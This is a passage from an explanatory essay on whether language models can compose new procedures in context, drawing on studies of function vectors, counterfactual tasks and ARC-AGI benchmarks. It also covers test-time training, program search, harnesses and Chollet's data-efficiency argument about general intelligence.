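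Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors for new tasks by adding and subtracting old ones. They had vectors for copying the first item in a list, copying the last item and naming the first country's capital. Adding "copy last" to "first capital" and subtracting "copy first" should give "last capital". For one of their prompts, "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the answer would be Paris. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks of this type.

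| Task, applied to the last item | Prompt with ten examples | Vector taken from such prompts | Vector made by adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter only | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
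| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

On three of the eight tasks, the constructed vector worked better than ten examples of the task, so GPT-J could perform some combinations that it often failed to pick up from a prompt. On other tasks, the constructed vector was nearly useless. Todd and colleagues suggest that adding vectors works when one part of the task selects a word and the other part changes it, because these may use different mechanisms in the network.

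*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) tested sums of vectors that each change the word, such as one for finding the opposite and one for translating into French. The sums did fairly well, but not as well as vectors optimised on ten examples of the combined task. In both studies the researchers chose which vectors to add, so the experiments show that stored procedures can sometimes be combined inside a network, but not that the network finds the right combination by itself.

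### When is a task new to a language model?

Garg and colleagues knew every function that their network had seen. When outsiders test a commercial language model, a question that seems new may have appeared in the pretraining text, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when the training data is open, it may run to trillions of words, too many to rule out every version of a task. The paper also cites a study that found that between 1% and 45% of the material in widely used benchmarks appeared in training data.

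To test whether models can copy sequences they haven't seen before, Niu and colleagues built prompts from random words. A prompt might contain "category 40 ids node", then some unrelated words, then "category 40 ids". The right continuation is "node", and this sequence almost certainly never appeared in the training data. They tested the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same public data and range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Every model with at least 410 million weights got 93% or more of the prompts right. These models must therefore have learned to copy in general, not just to repeat particular phrases.

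The models did much worse on another very simple rule. Each example listed four random words and then repeated one of them, always from the same position. The models had to pick the word in that position from a new list.

| Position of the word to copy | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 88% |
| Second | 22% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 34% |
| Last | 90% | 99% |

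Picking one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time. The four rules are equally short as programs, and a search over them would need only one example with four different words. If models built the shortest procedure that fits the examples, which word a rule repeats should make little difference. The results fit Chollet's emphasis on familiarity better, since text probably repeats the first or last item of a list more often than the second. These models are small by current standards, and Llama 3.1 was released in 2024.

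Niu and colleagues also found that every size of Pythia copied random words less accurately when the words were rarer in ordinary text. They conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but isn't a symbolic algorithm, because a symbolic copying rule would work equally well for any word. That conclusion may be too strong. A rare word's vector gets few updates in training, so a network with a general copying procedure might still misidentify the word.

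Random words guarantee that the input is new, but the models have certainly seen copying before. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) instead try to guarantee that the combination of skills is new. They pick k skills at random from a list of N and ask the model to write a text that uses all k. The number of possible sets grows roughly as N to the power of k. With 100 skills and k = 5 there are about 75 million sets, so for most of them the model probably hasn't seen a text that combines exactly those skills.

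A model that succeeds on most random sets must therefore be combining skills in ways that its training text did not show. This is good evidence that language models don't only reproduce text they were trained on. It is weaker evidence that they can build procedures, because a metaphor and a logical fallacy can appear in the same paragraph without depending on each other, while each step in a program has to work on the result of the one before.

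### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another way to avoid the problem is to change a rule in a familiar task, so that the new version is about as complex but much rarer in text. Addition in base 7 is a common choice. The digits run from 0 to 6, so 6 + 5 is one seven and four ones, written 14, and 66 + 50 is 146. Ordinary addition gives 116, which is a valid base-7 number but the wrong answer.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes sample answers to this sum. One response lists steps for adding in base 7 but still arrives at 116. Another converts the numbers to base 10, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts that back to 146 in base 7. We would expect the wrong answer, 116, if the prompt had led the model to retrieve the usual procedure for addition. The correct answer seems to come from a chain of familiar steps, which the model could write out one at a time.

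The best-known collection of such tests is Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). It has 11 tasks, and the models tested included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). All the models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. Separate questions checked that the models had understood the new rule. For base 7, a question might ask which number follows 66 (the answer is 100). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks.

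In most cases the models also did better than chance on the altered versions, so they weren't just repeating memorised answers. The gap between the two versions shows that their skill depended heavily on training with the usual rule, but it doesn't prove retrieval. A network that constructs procedures and then executes them unreliably would show a gap too. People who understand base 7 also make more mistakes in it than in base 10, because they have had less practice.

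The models in that study are long out of date, and there is little evidence about how well the newest ones handle such changes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) still uses base-7 addition to test DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. Its worked example is a problem on which the first three attempts all failed, but one example can't show how common such failures are. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), lists counting and multiplying long numbers among the failures that persist, but the studies it cites for them date from 2023 and 2024. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 still fail in these ways.

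The argument over letter-string analogies shows how hard it is to say why a model fails an altered task. In the ordinary version, if "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" should change to "ijl". An early study reported that GPT-3 could solve such problems. *Response* (2023) replied with modified versions, such as ones with larger steps between the letters, and concluded that the results might not support the original claim about GPT-3's reasoning.

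Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave language models letter-string analogies that used a reordered alphabet. For example, if the prompt gives the alphabet as g, k, b, t, m, and "gkb" changes to "gkt", then "kbt" should change to "kbm". The models did worse on these problems than on ones with the normal alphabet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they extended the tests to alphabets made of symbols, tested people as well as GPT models, and added comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues.

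*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation for the first results on shuffled alphabets. To find the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to count positions, and language models were bad at counting. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code to count, and significantly worse when it couldn't.

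That result suggests that GPT-4 often worked out the right rule but failed to carry it out. If so, wrong answers don't prove that a model can't find new rules. But the result doesn't show that the forward pass can handle the altered alphabet, because GPT-4 wrote a program and ordinary software did the counting.

### Operations that appear only in the prompt

A prompt that demonstrates the parts of a task and then asks for the whole comes closest to testing whether in-context learning builds new procedures. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tried this with 12 open models on nine tasks from *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024). In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash means "swap the words". The prompt has three kinds of example, in random order.

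- `* Dry Lie` becomes `Wet Stand`.
- `Sad Less #` becomes `Less Sad`.
- `* Eager Proud #` becomes `Humble Listless`.

Given `* Rich Humble #`, the model should answer `Proud Poor`. Opposites and swaps are familiar, but the symbols get their meanings only from the prompt.

Extra examples of the combined task helped the models, but extra examples of the separate parts usually made them worse. For the original Llama model with 13 billion weights, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each part rose from 2 to 30. Liu and colleagues found that a model often matched the question to examples of one part and performed only that part. With more examples of opposites in the prompt, it became more likely to give the opposites without swapping them.

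Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples didn't reliably fix this. One model correctly turned `* Grow Respect #` into `Shrink Disrespect #`, but then applied both operations instead of only the remaining one, `#`, and got `Respect Grow`.

Liu and colleagues then labelled every example with the steps it belonged to. An example of a swap now read "Step 1: ???", followed by its input as step 2 and its output as step 3. With 30 examples of each part and only two of the combined task, accuracy averaged over the 12 models was 64% with plain examples, 67% with intermediate results and 73% with the labels as well. Their theory suggests labels should help because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps when a learner knows which examples belong to which step, rather than in proportion to the number of steps when it has to work out the whole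 task from complete examples. Intermediate results helped in a similar way in Thomm and colleagues' pointer task.

The newer and larger models did better. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, scored 77% with plain examples and 92% with intermediate results, and adding the labels did not raise its score further. So the failure to combine parts may be disappearing as models improve, though Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or other models of that strength.

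Whether a network can combine two operations also depends on which operations they are. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network that processes its internal vectors repeatedly before it answers. It learned from examples in which one operation, or two together, transformed a small pattern of coloured squares. It solved all 72 tasks that combined rotating the pattern with moving it, 47 of 72 that combined reflecting with moving, and none of 72 that combined swapping colours with moving. It solved only 26 of 72 tasks that involved swapping colours alone, so its failure on the last combination is at least partly a failure to learn colour swapping.

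For the strongest current models, the closest thing to such a test is ARC-AGI-1, in which a model must solve each puzzle from a few examples. Chollet treated these puzzles as the test of whether a model can build new procedures in a forward pass, so by his criterion GPT-6 Astra's score of 92% without written steps is strong evidence that it can. But hundreds of the puzzles have been public since 2019, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the puzzles, or of the rules behind them, were new to the model.

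## What changes when a system can search or learn at test time?

In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few input-output pairs of small coloured grids and must produce the output for a new input. The grids have up to 30 cells on a side and ten possible colours, which language models usually receive as digits. In a made-up puzzle with single-row grids, where 0 is black, 3 is green and 5 is grey, 5 0 5 0 becomes 0 3 0 3, and 0 5 0 0 becomes 0 0 3 0. The rule is to move each grey cell one place to the right and colour it green, so 5 5 0 0 should become 0 3 3 0. Real puzzles involve ideas such as symmetry, gravity, counting and finding a way through a maze, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

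Chollet wanted a test that nobody could pass by retrieval. Each task has its own rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he started with Knoop in 2024, keeps the puzzles used for official scores off the internet. The puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting and simple geometry, and no language or facts. People find most of them easy, and Knoop and Chollet report that one person could solve 98% of the private set.

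The puzzles still share a narrow domain of grids and shapes, so a programmer can list the likely operations and have a computer try combinations of them. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 19% this way, and an ensemble of such programs from that period solved nearly half the tasks. Base language models that answered directly did much worse. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet estimates that they grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their scores on the first version of the benchmark rose only from 0% to around 10%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 92% without written steps, but in 2024 the low scores led researchers towards methods that search or learn while solving the test puzzle.

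### Training on the puzzle itself

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues made test-time training popular for ARC puzzles in 2024. They started with a language model with 8 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles. For each new puzzle, the method follows these steps.

1. Hide one of the puzzle's own examples and use the others as a prompt. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice problems with known answers.
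2. Make more practice problems by rotating and mirroring the grids and swapping colours. The eight rotations and reflections of a square turn three problems into 24.
3. Run a few steps of gradient descent on these problems. To save time, this changes only a small set of extra weights attached to the network.
4. Predict the answer for several rotated versions of the puzzle, undo the rotations and choose the most common answer.
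5. Throw the extra weights away and start again with the next puzzle.

The system scored 53% on the public evaluation puzzles, so gradient descent can learn something useful from three examples if it starts from the right weights. Getting those weights took ordinary pretraining and a large set of practice puzzles, which are not counted in the three examples.

### Writing programs and checking them

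Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a language model for program search instead. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle, and ordinary software ran them on the examples and threw out those that gave a wrong grid. This method scored 43%, according to Knoop and Chollet. GPT-4o scored only about 5% when it answered directly, and Greenblatt hadn't fine-tuned it on ARC puzzles, so the improvement is good evidence that search helps by itself.

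Each doubling of the number of programs added about the same number of points. We would expect this if puzzles vary enormously in difficulty. A model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the right program needs about a thousand attempts, and at one in a million it needs about a million. If the puzzles are spread evenly across these orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve about the same number of new puzzles.

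Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. That is about 49,000 times as many as Greenblatt used, close to the 50,000-fold growth of the language models. If "beating" means scoring the 85% required for the grand prize, the extra search would add 42 points, compared with the ten that came from larger models. But his estimate extends Greenblatt's trend far beyond the data, and the search would be too expensive to be practical.

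*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared writing a program with predicting the output grid directly. Both versions started from the same 8-billion-weight Llama model and trained on the same 100,000 synthetic puzzles. The program-writing version generated 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. It solved 18.8% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, compared with 15.3% for direct prediction.

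The two versions mostly solved different puzzles. A combined system, which used direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples, solved 26.5%. This implies that both versions could solve at most about 7.5% of the puzzles. The split stayed much the same when Li and colleagues retrained the networks from different random starts, so it wasn't due to chance. Programs did better on exact calculations and on puzzles that combined several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier visual patterns. Chollet draws roughly the same division between the two kinds of abstraction, although here gradient descent trained both versions.

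Checking the programs on the examples worked fairly well, as about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong output for the test grid. Direct prediction can't be checked in this way, but test-time training raised its score from 19.3% to 29.8% in one comparison. The largest combined system used 400,000 practice puzzles, up to 20,000 programs per test puzzle and test-time training, and reached 54.4%. The average person scores 60.2% on the same puzzles.

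### New combinations of known operations

These scores don't show how new the test puzzles were to the models. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, ran a smaller experiment in which he controlled what the systems were trained on. He used 14 simple tasks, such as mirroring a grid, moving it up one row or turning its coloured cells green, along with some two-step combinations. Seven test tasks combined the same operations in new ways. One of them used the rule from the made-up puzzle above.

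His program search, GridCoder 2, works one instruction at a time.

1. A network looks at the current grid and the target grid and assigns a probability to each possible next instruction, using a language of 34 primitives.
2. The software adds the extended programs to a queue, ordered by their overall probability.
3. It takes the most probable program from the queue, runs its last instruction and gives the resulting grid back to the network.
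4. It repeats this until a result matches the target or three minutes have passed.

Ouellette compared this with the test-time training system that came second in the 2024 competition. He first trained its network from scratch on the 14 tasks, then restored its usual advantages one by one. Each score below covers ten puzzles from each of the seven tasks.

| System | Score on new combinations |
|---|---|
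| Program search | 80% |
| The same network without search | 10% |
| Test-time training, network trained from scratch | 10% |
| The same, with rotated and mirrored training tasks | 36% |
| Pretrained language model, with those extra tasks but no test-time training | 50% |
| The same, with test-time training | 90% |

Ouellette concludes that program search can compose new solutions, whereas test-time training mainly brings out knowledge a model already has. But the two methods had different tasks. Program search received one input and its output, and it succeeded if it found any program that turned the input into the output. Test-time training received three input-output pairs and had to produce the output for a fourth input, which is harder.

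Ouellette describes a program that moved a picture to the right without clearing the left column, because that column was already empty. He presents it as a more efficient solution than his own. But on a grid with something in the left column, the program would leave it there and give the wrong answer. Some of the 80% may therefore be programs that fit one grid without implementing the rule. Comparing the same network's 80% with search and 10% without it is fairer, because the test was the same in both cases.

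The last two rows are also less damaging to test-time training than his conclusion suggests. One task was to turn the coloured cells green and move them diagonally. The pretrained model solved none of the ten puzzles of this kind without test-time training, and nine with it. No rotation or reflection of the 14 training tasks produces this combination of recolouring and movement. The network trained from scratch solved only one puzzle, so pretrained knowledge was clearly necessary, and the pretraining text may have included something similar. But it probably didn't include this exact rule, and it seems at least as likely that a few steps of gradient descent combined the two operations.

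Ouellette points out that none of the 14 original tasks moved a grid to the left, but a mirrored version of "move right" does. Adding rotated and mirrored tasks raised the score on "move left" from 0% to 90% because that task was no longer new. He suspects that the score reported by Akyürek and colleagues has a similar problem, since they used a pretrained model, public puzzles and synthetic training tasks that could overlap with the test.

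### o3 and long chains of thought

The largest jump on the first ARC-AGI benchmark came from OpenAI's o3, which worked in ordinary text. It followed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. In the basic version of this training, the reward depends on whether the chain ends in the right answer.

Over many rounds of training, useful behaviours such as testing a guess and backtracking after a mistake become more common. The model's weights are frozen when it is given a new puzzle, but it can still propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. It can also generate many separate chains of reasoning, from which the system chooses an answer.

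ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings. The last column is the article's token counts divided by the number of attempts (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | about 56,000 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | about 56,000 |

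The attempts were equally long at both settings, but o3 made 170 times as many at the more expensive one, which added 12 points. Most of its improvement over GPT-4o's 5% had already appeared with six attempts, and must have come from what o3 had learned to do within a single chain of thought.

In the same post, Chollet describes o3 as a program search guided by deep learning, with chains of thought as the programs. He speculates that a second model scores partial chains and steers the search, somewhat like the game-playing system AlphaZero. The equal length of the attempts doesn't show whether this happens within them. A single model that has learned to correct itself could produce the same results.

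He also names two ways o3 falls short of the program search he had in mind. A chain of thought isn't code, so a computer can't run it on the examples to check whether it works. He also thought such systems depended on chains of thought written by people. DeepSeek weakened the second point a month later, when it reported that its R1-Zero model had learned to write long chains through reinforcement learning without human examples. The first point still matters, although many systems now also let the model write and run code.

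o3's cost is uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for the model at the time. ARC Prize first put the expensive setting at around $3,000 per puzzle, and in March 2025 raised this to possibly $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* recounts. The figures in the table date from December 2025 and use the price of o3-pro, a related model. *Deep Learning with Python* still gives the higher estimates of about $200 and over $20,000. On any of these estimates, people were cheaper at roughly $5 per puzzle.

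### How much came from practice?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 it submitted on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because those puzzles exist for training, and o3 still had to solve test puzzles whose rules it hadn't seen. But ARC Prize couldn't test a version without that training before publishing the scores, so it's unclear how much the training helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but it was a different model and used less computation, so its lower score doesn't show how much the training puzzles helped either.

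Li and colleagues tested how much practice on synthetic puzzles helps. People wrote programs for 100 training puzzles, and each program could also generate new input grids. GPT-4 then invented new puzzles by mixing descriptions of the originals, and a smaller model wrote the code. Accuracy rose with the number of synthetic puzzles, but extra human-written programs soon stopped helping. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of the smaller model, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 18.8% for the program-writing system and from 13.5% to 15.3% for direct prediction. Better practice puzzles made the search more effective, presumably because the network learned to propose more useful programs.

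A lab can practise for ARC-AGI by generating as many similar puzzles as it wants, although Chollet calls it a game that people can't practise for, at least in theory. Secret test puzzles prevent a model from memorising answers, but the model can still become familiar with grids, common transformations and the style of the puzzle writers.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the puzzle format but used rules with more steps, which made exhaustive search harder. People needed five minutes per puzzle on average. Base language models fell back to about 0%, and o3 reportedly scored 3.0% in May 2025. We would expect a smaller drop if o3 had acquired a general ability to build new programs, although the new puzzles also require longer programs and leave more room for mistakes.

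Scores then rose quickly again. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Its creators, two researchers at NVIDIA, had fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion weights. Commercial models scored much higher, with GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly reaching 92.5% in July 2026. By March 2026, The Decoder was already calling the first two benchmarks effectively saturated, and attributed this largely to the software people had built around the models.

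There is some direct evidence that commercial models have trained on ARC puzzles. The foundation reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, referred to the puzzles' colours by name in its reasoning and matched them to the right digits, although the prompt contained only the digits and didn't mention ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but it doesn't prove that Google trained for the test, because the model could have learned the colour scheme from public puzzles or online discussions of them.

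Both search and practice therefore contributed, but the evidence for each is strongest in different systems. Greenblatt's result and Ouellette's comparison with and without search show large gains from search alone. Outsiders can't separate the effects of search and practice in the commercial models, because reinforcement learning on similar puzzles would also teach a model to search better on them.

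### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The third version of the benchmark is much harder to practise for because it replaces fixed examples with short games. A player gets no instructions and has to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize set the standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

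When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which puzzled OpenAI because it was low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI blamed the harness, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of keeping the reasoning and summarising old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every provider to keep the comparison fair.

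ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, using features the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores on unpublished games. The table rounds the cost of each complete run to the nearest thousand dollars.

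| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

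On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a very large improvement for two months. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

The bottom row of the table is the most surprising. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra has little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it scores 96.7% in the second harness. Most of the gain at that setting probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game, so the model doesn't have to rediscover moves it has already tried. More search can't explain the gain, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the second harness on the games it solved in both.

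This also makes the 62.7% score hard to interpret. People playing the games remember what happened between moves, so a harness that discards most of the model's context is arguably the less natural test. But ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes, and Astra at its highest setting still missed more than a third of the possible score.

Astra's notes are relevant to Chollet's argument because they look like program synthesis. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another harness, PRO-LONG, it could run code and wrote a small library of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Nobody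 supplied the primitives for these programs, so the frozen network was building new symbolic models from a small amount of experience.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. This comparison covers sample efficiency at test time and excludes the vast amount of data used to train Astra. But a complete run cost at least $17,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

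It is unclear how much training on similar games contributed. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, and OpenAI had studied its failures on the benchmark closely by July. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. A company could generate thousands of practice games in the same style, as Li and colleagues did with the earlier puzzles, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

Harnesses help other models too. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The higher score is self-reported, and outside teams can usually run only the public games. But extra software doesn't always help. One of the three winning teams at the June milestone of ARC Prize 2026 got its best score after turning off all the extra software in its entry. The competition's final results are due on 4 December.

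### Letting code combine the parts

Besides preserving memory, a harness can take over combining skills, which networks often do badly. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, test this idea with a design called a Recursive Language Model. For example, the task might be to count how many of 10,000 short questions ask about a place.

1. The harness stores the questions in a file, so that they never fill up the model's context.
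2. The main model writes a program that splits the file into small batches.
3. For each batch, the program calls a fresh copy of the model and asks it to label the questions.
4. Ordinary code adds up the labels and returns the total to the main model.

With 80,000 questions, the same program runs for longer. The whole task may be far larger than anything in training, but each call to the model contains a short, familiar problem. Zhang and colleagues call this property "locally in-distribution".

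They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often did well on the short versions but struggled with the long ones. In the recursive harness, which let the model write code that called copies of itself, it learned more slowly, but its scores on short and long tasks stayed close together. Simpler harnesses that allowed code but not these calls did well when code alone could solve the task, as in following links through a graph. They did worse when the model had to judge the meaning of every item.

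The strategies also carried over between subjects. A model that had learned to find texts with a similar writing style did better at finding similar mathematics problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking documents. The harness therefore achieved the two kinds of generalisation that SCAN tests, to longer cases and to new pairings, by ensuring the network itself didn't have to generalise far.

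The results were weaker on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share an obvious strategy with the training tasks. The table shows average scores for the original Qwen model and a stronger, newer one.

| System | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | Qwen3.8, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary coding-agent harness | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
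| With reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| With reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| With supervised training on synthetic solutions | not reported | 58.5 |

The recursive harness made the weaker model worse, so a model must already be fairly good at dividing up a problem to benefit from it. The stronger model gained almost 16 points without any extra training, but excluding one of the eight benchmarks reduces the gain to about nine points. That benchmark has about 456 million tokens of documents, far too much for a model to read directly, and the model alone scored zero on it.

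Reinforcement learning on the short tasks added only 2.4 points for the stronger model. To do better, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate set of examples from each benchmark and asked it to find a strategy. Claude then built synthetic tasks that had different content but could be solved with the same strategy. Training on about 9,500 solutions raised the average from 46.1 to 58.5. The resulting model, RLM-27B, handed work to copies of itself in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns.

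This training is efficient because the main model can learn to organise the work without practising the whole task. It is also aimed at the benchmarks, since the model practised a strategy chosen for each type of question, although it didn't see the test questions. So the 12-point gain shows that a model can learn to apply a suitable decomposition, while the 2.4-point gain is a better guide to how well it finds one for an unfamiliar problem.

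Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine whole tasks. They took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in random chains of four, where each right answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were independent, it should have completed about 90% of the chains, or more, since it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55%, because it tried to solve all four in one growing context. When told to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 47%. After training on examples of this handoff, it completed 77.5%. The same training lowered the score of the original Qwen model, which hadn't first learned to solve the individual tasks, from 19% to 10%.

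## What follows for claims of general intelligence?

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet defines intelligence as the ratio between the information a system has, from past experience or innate knowledge, and the range of new situations it can handle with that information. To measure it, one would hold the information constant and test the system on tasks its creators could not have anticipated.

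On this definition, skill at a fixed task is very weak evidence of intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Chollet writes that researchers learned little about the human mind from it. Engineers can always increase skill at a known task by adding data or hand-written rules. Chollet says that with nearly unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar stored case could play video games better than people.

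Most other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it learned. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2025 a group that included Gary Marcus proposed defining it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured over ten abilities. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has used a much easier standard, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes as an AI agent creating a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

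A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose engineers took the Atari network that needed 924 hours of play per game, trained one for every existing game, and added a switch that picked the right one. If each network played as well as a good human player, the collection would pass any test of breadth and performance within games. But if someone then released a new game, a professional would play it well after two hours, while the collection would need more than five weeks of non-stop play, so it would fail Chollet's test. A bright ten-year-old would pass Chollet's test because she learns new games quickly, but she can't do most paid work.

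Chollet's ratio counts only information, but he also objects to wasted computation, complaining that o3's results felt like "cracking a code with a supercomputer". A program search that learned a rule from two examples after a thousand years of computing would do very well on the ratio as he states it. ARC-AGI-3's scoring follows the ratio in leaving out computation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that it counts actions in the game, not hidden computation. The scoring divides the person's action count by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level.

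### From inefficiency to "not generally intelligent"

The argument from data-inefficiency has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A generally intelligent system can learn any skill a person can, from about as little experience.
2. Gradient descent needs far more experience than a person does to learn a skill.
3. Current AI systems get their skills from gradient descent.
4. Once training stops, they can't combine those skills into new ones.
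5. So every new skill costs them far more experience than it costs a person, and they aren't generally intelligent.

Anyone who defines AGI by performance will reject the opening definition. The best reason to keep it is that a system that can do every job today but learns slowly will fall behind as jobs change. However, someone who only wants a contract checked has little reason to care how many contracts the system was trained on.

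Current systems get their skills mostly from gradient descent, although people also write the software around them. The claim that frozen networks can't combine skills is much more doubtful. It described many 2023 models, but GPT-6 Astra can chain four or five facts without writing anything down, and it invents a notation for games it hasn't seen. If the claim is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that needed a lot of data to train might still learn new things from very little.

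### What counts as human data?

Chollet says that gradient descent needs "many orders of magnitude more data than humans", but he gives no measurements. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The table gives rough figures using Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024 after training it on about 15 trillion tokens.

| What one counts | Person | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
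| Words | 100 million by about age 13 | 11 trillion |
| Raw data, including vision | 115 trillion bytes by age 4 | 60 trillion bytes |
| Inherited information | at most 0.8 billion bytes | very little, or 810 billion bytes if training counts as inheritance |

The model needed about 100,000 times as many words as a teenager. This ratio overstates how efficiently the teenager learned, because the teenager also learned from seeing, touching and trying things.

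The estimate for vision assumes 16,000 waking hours and two million bytes a second from the eyes, a kind of calculation popularised by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in more data than the model. But most of that data is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so most of the visual data can't be necessary for general intelligence.

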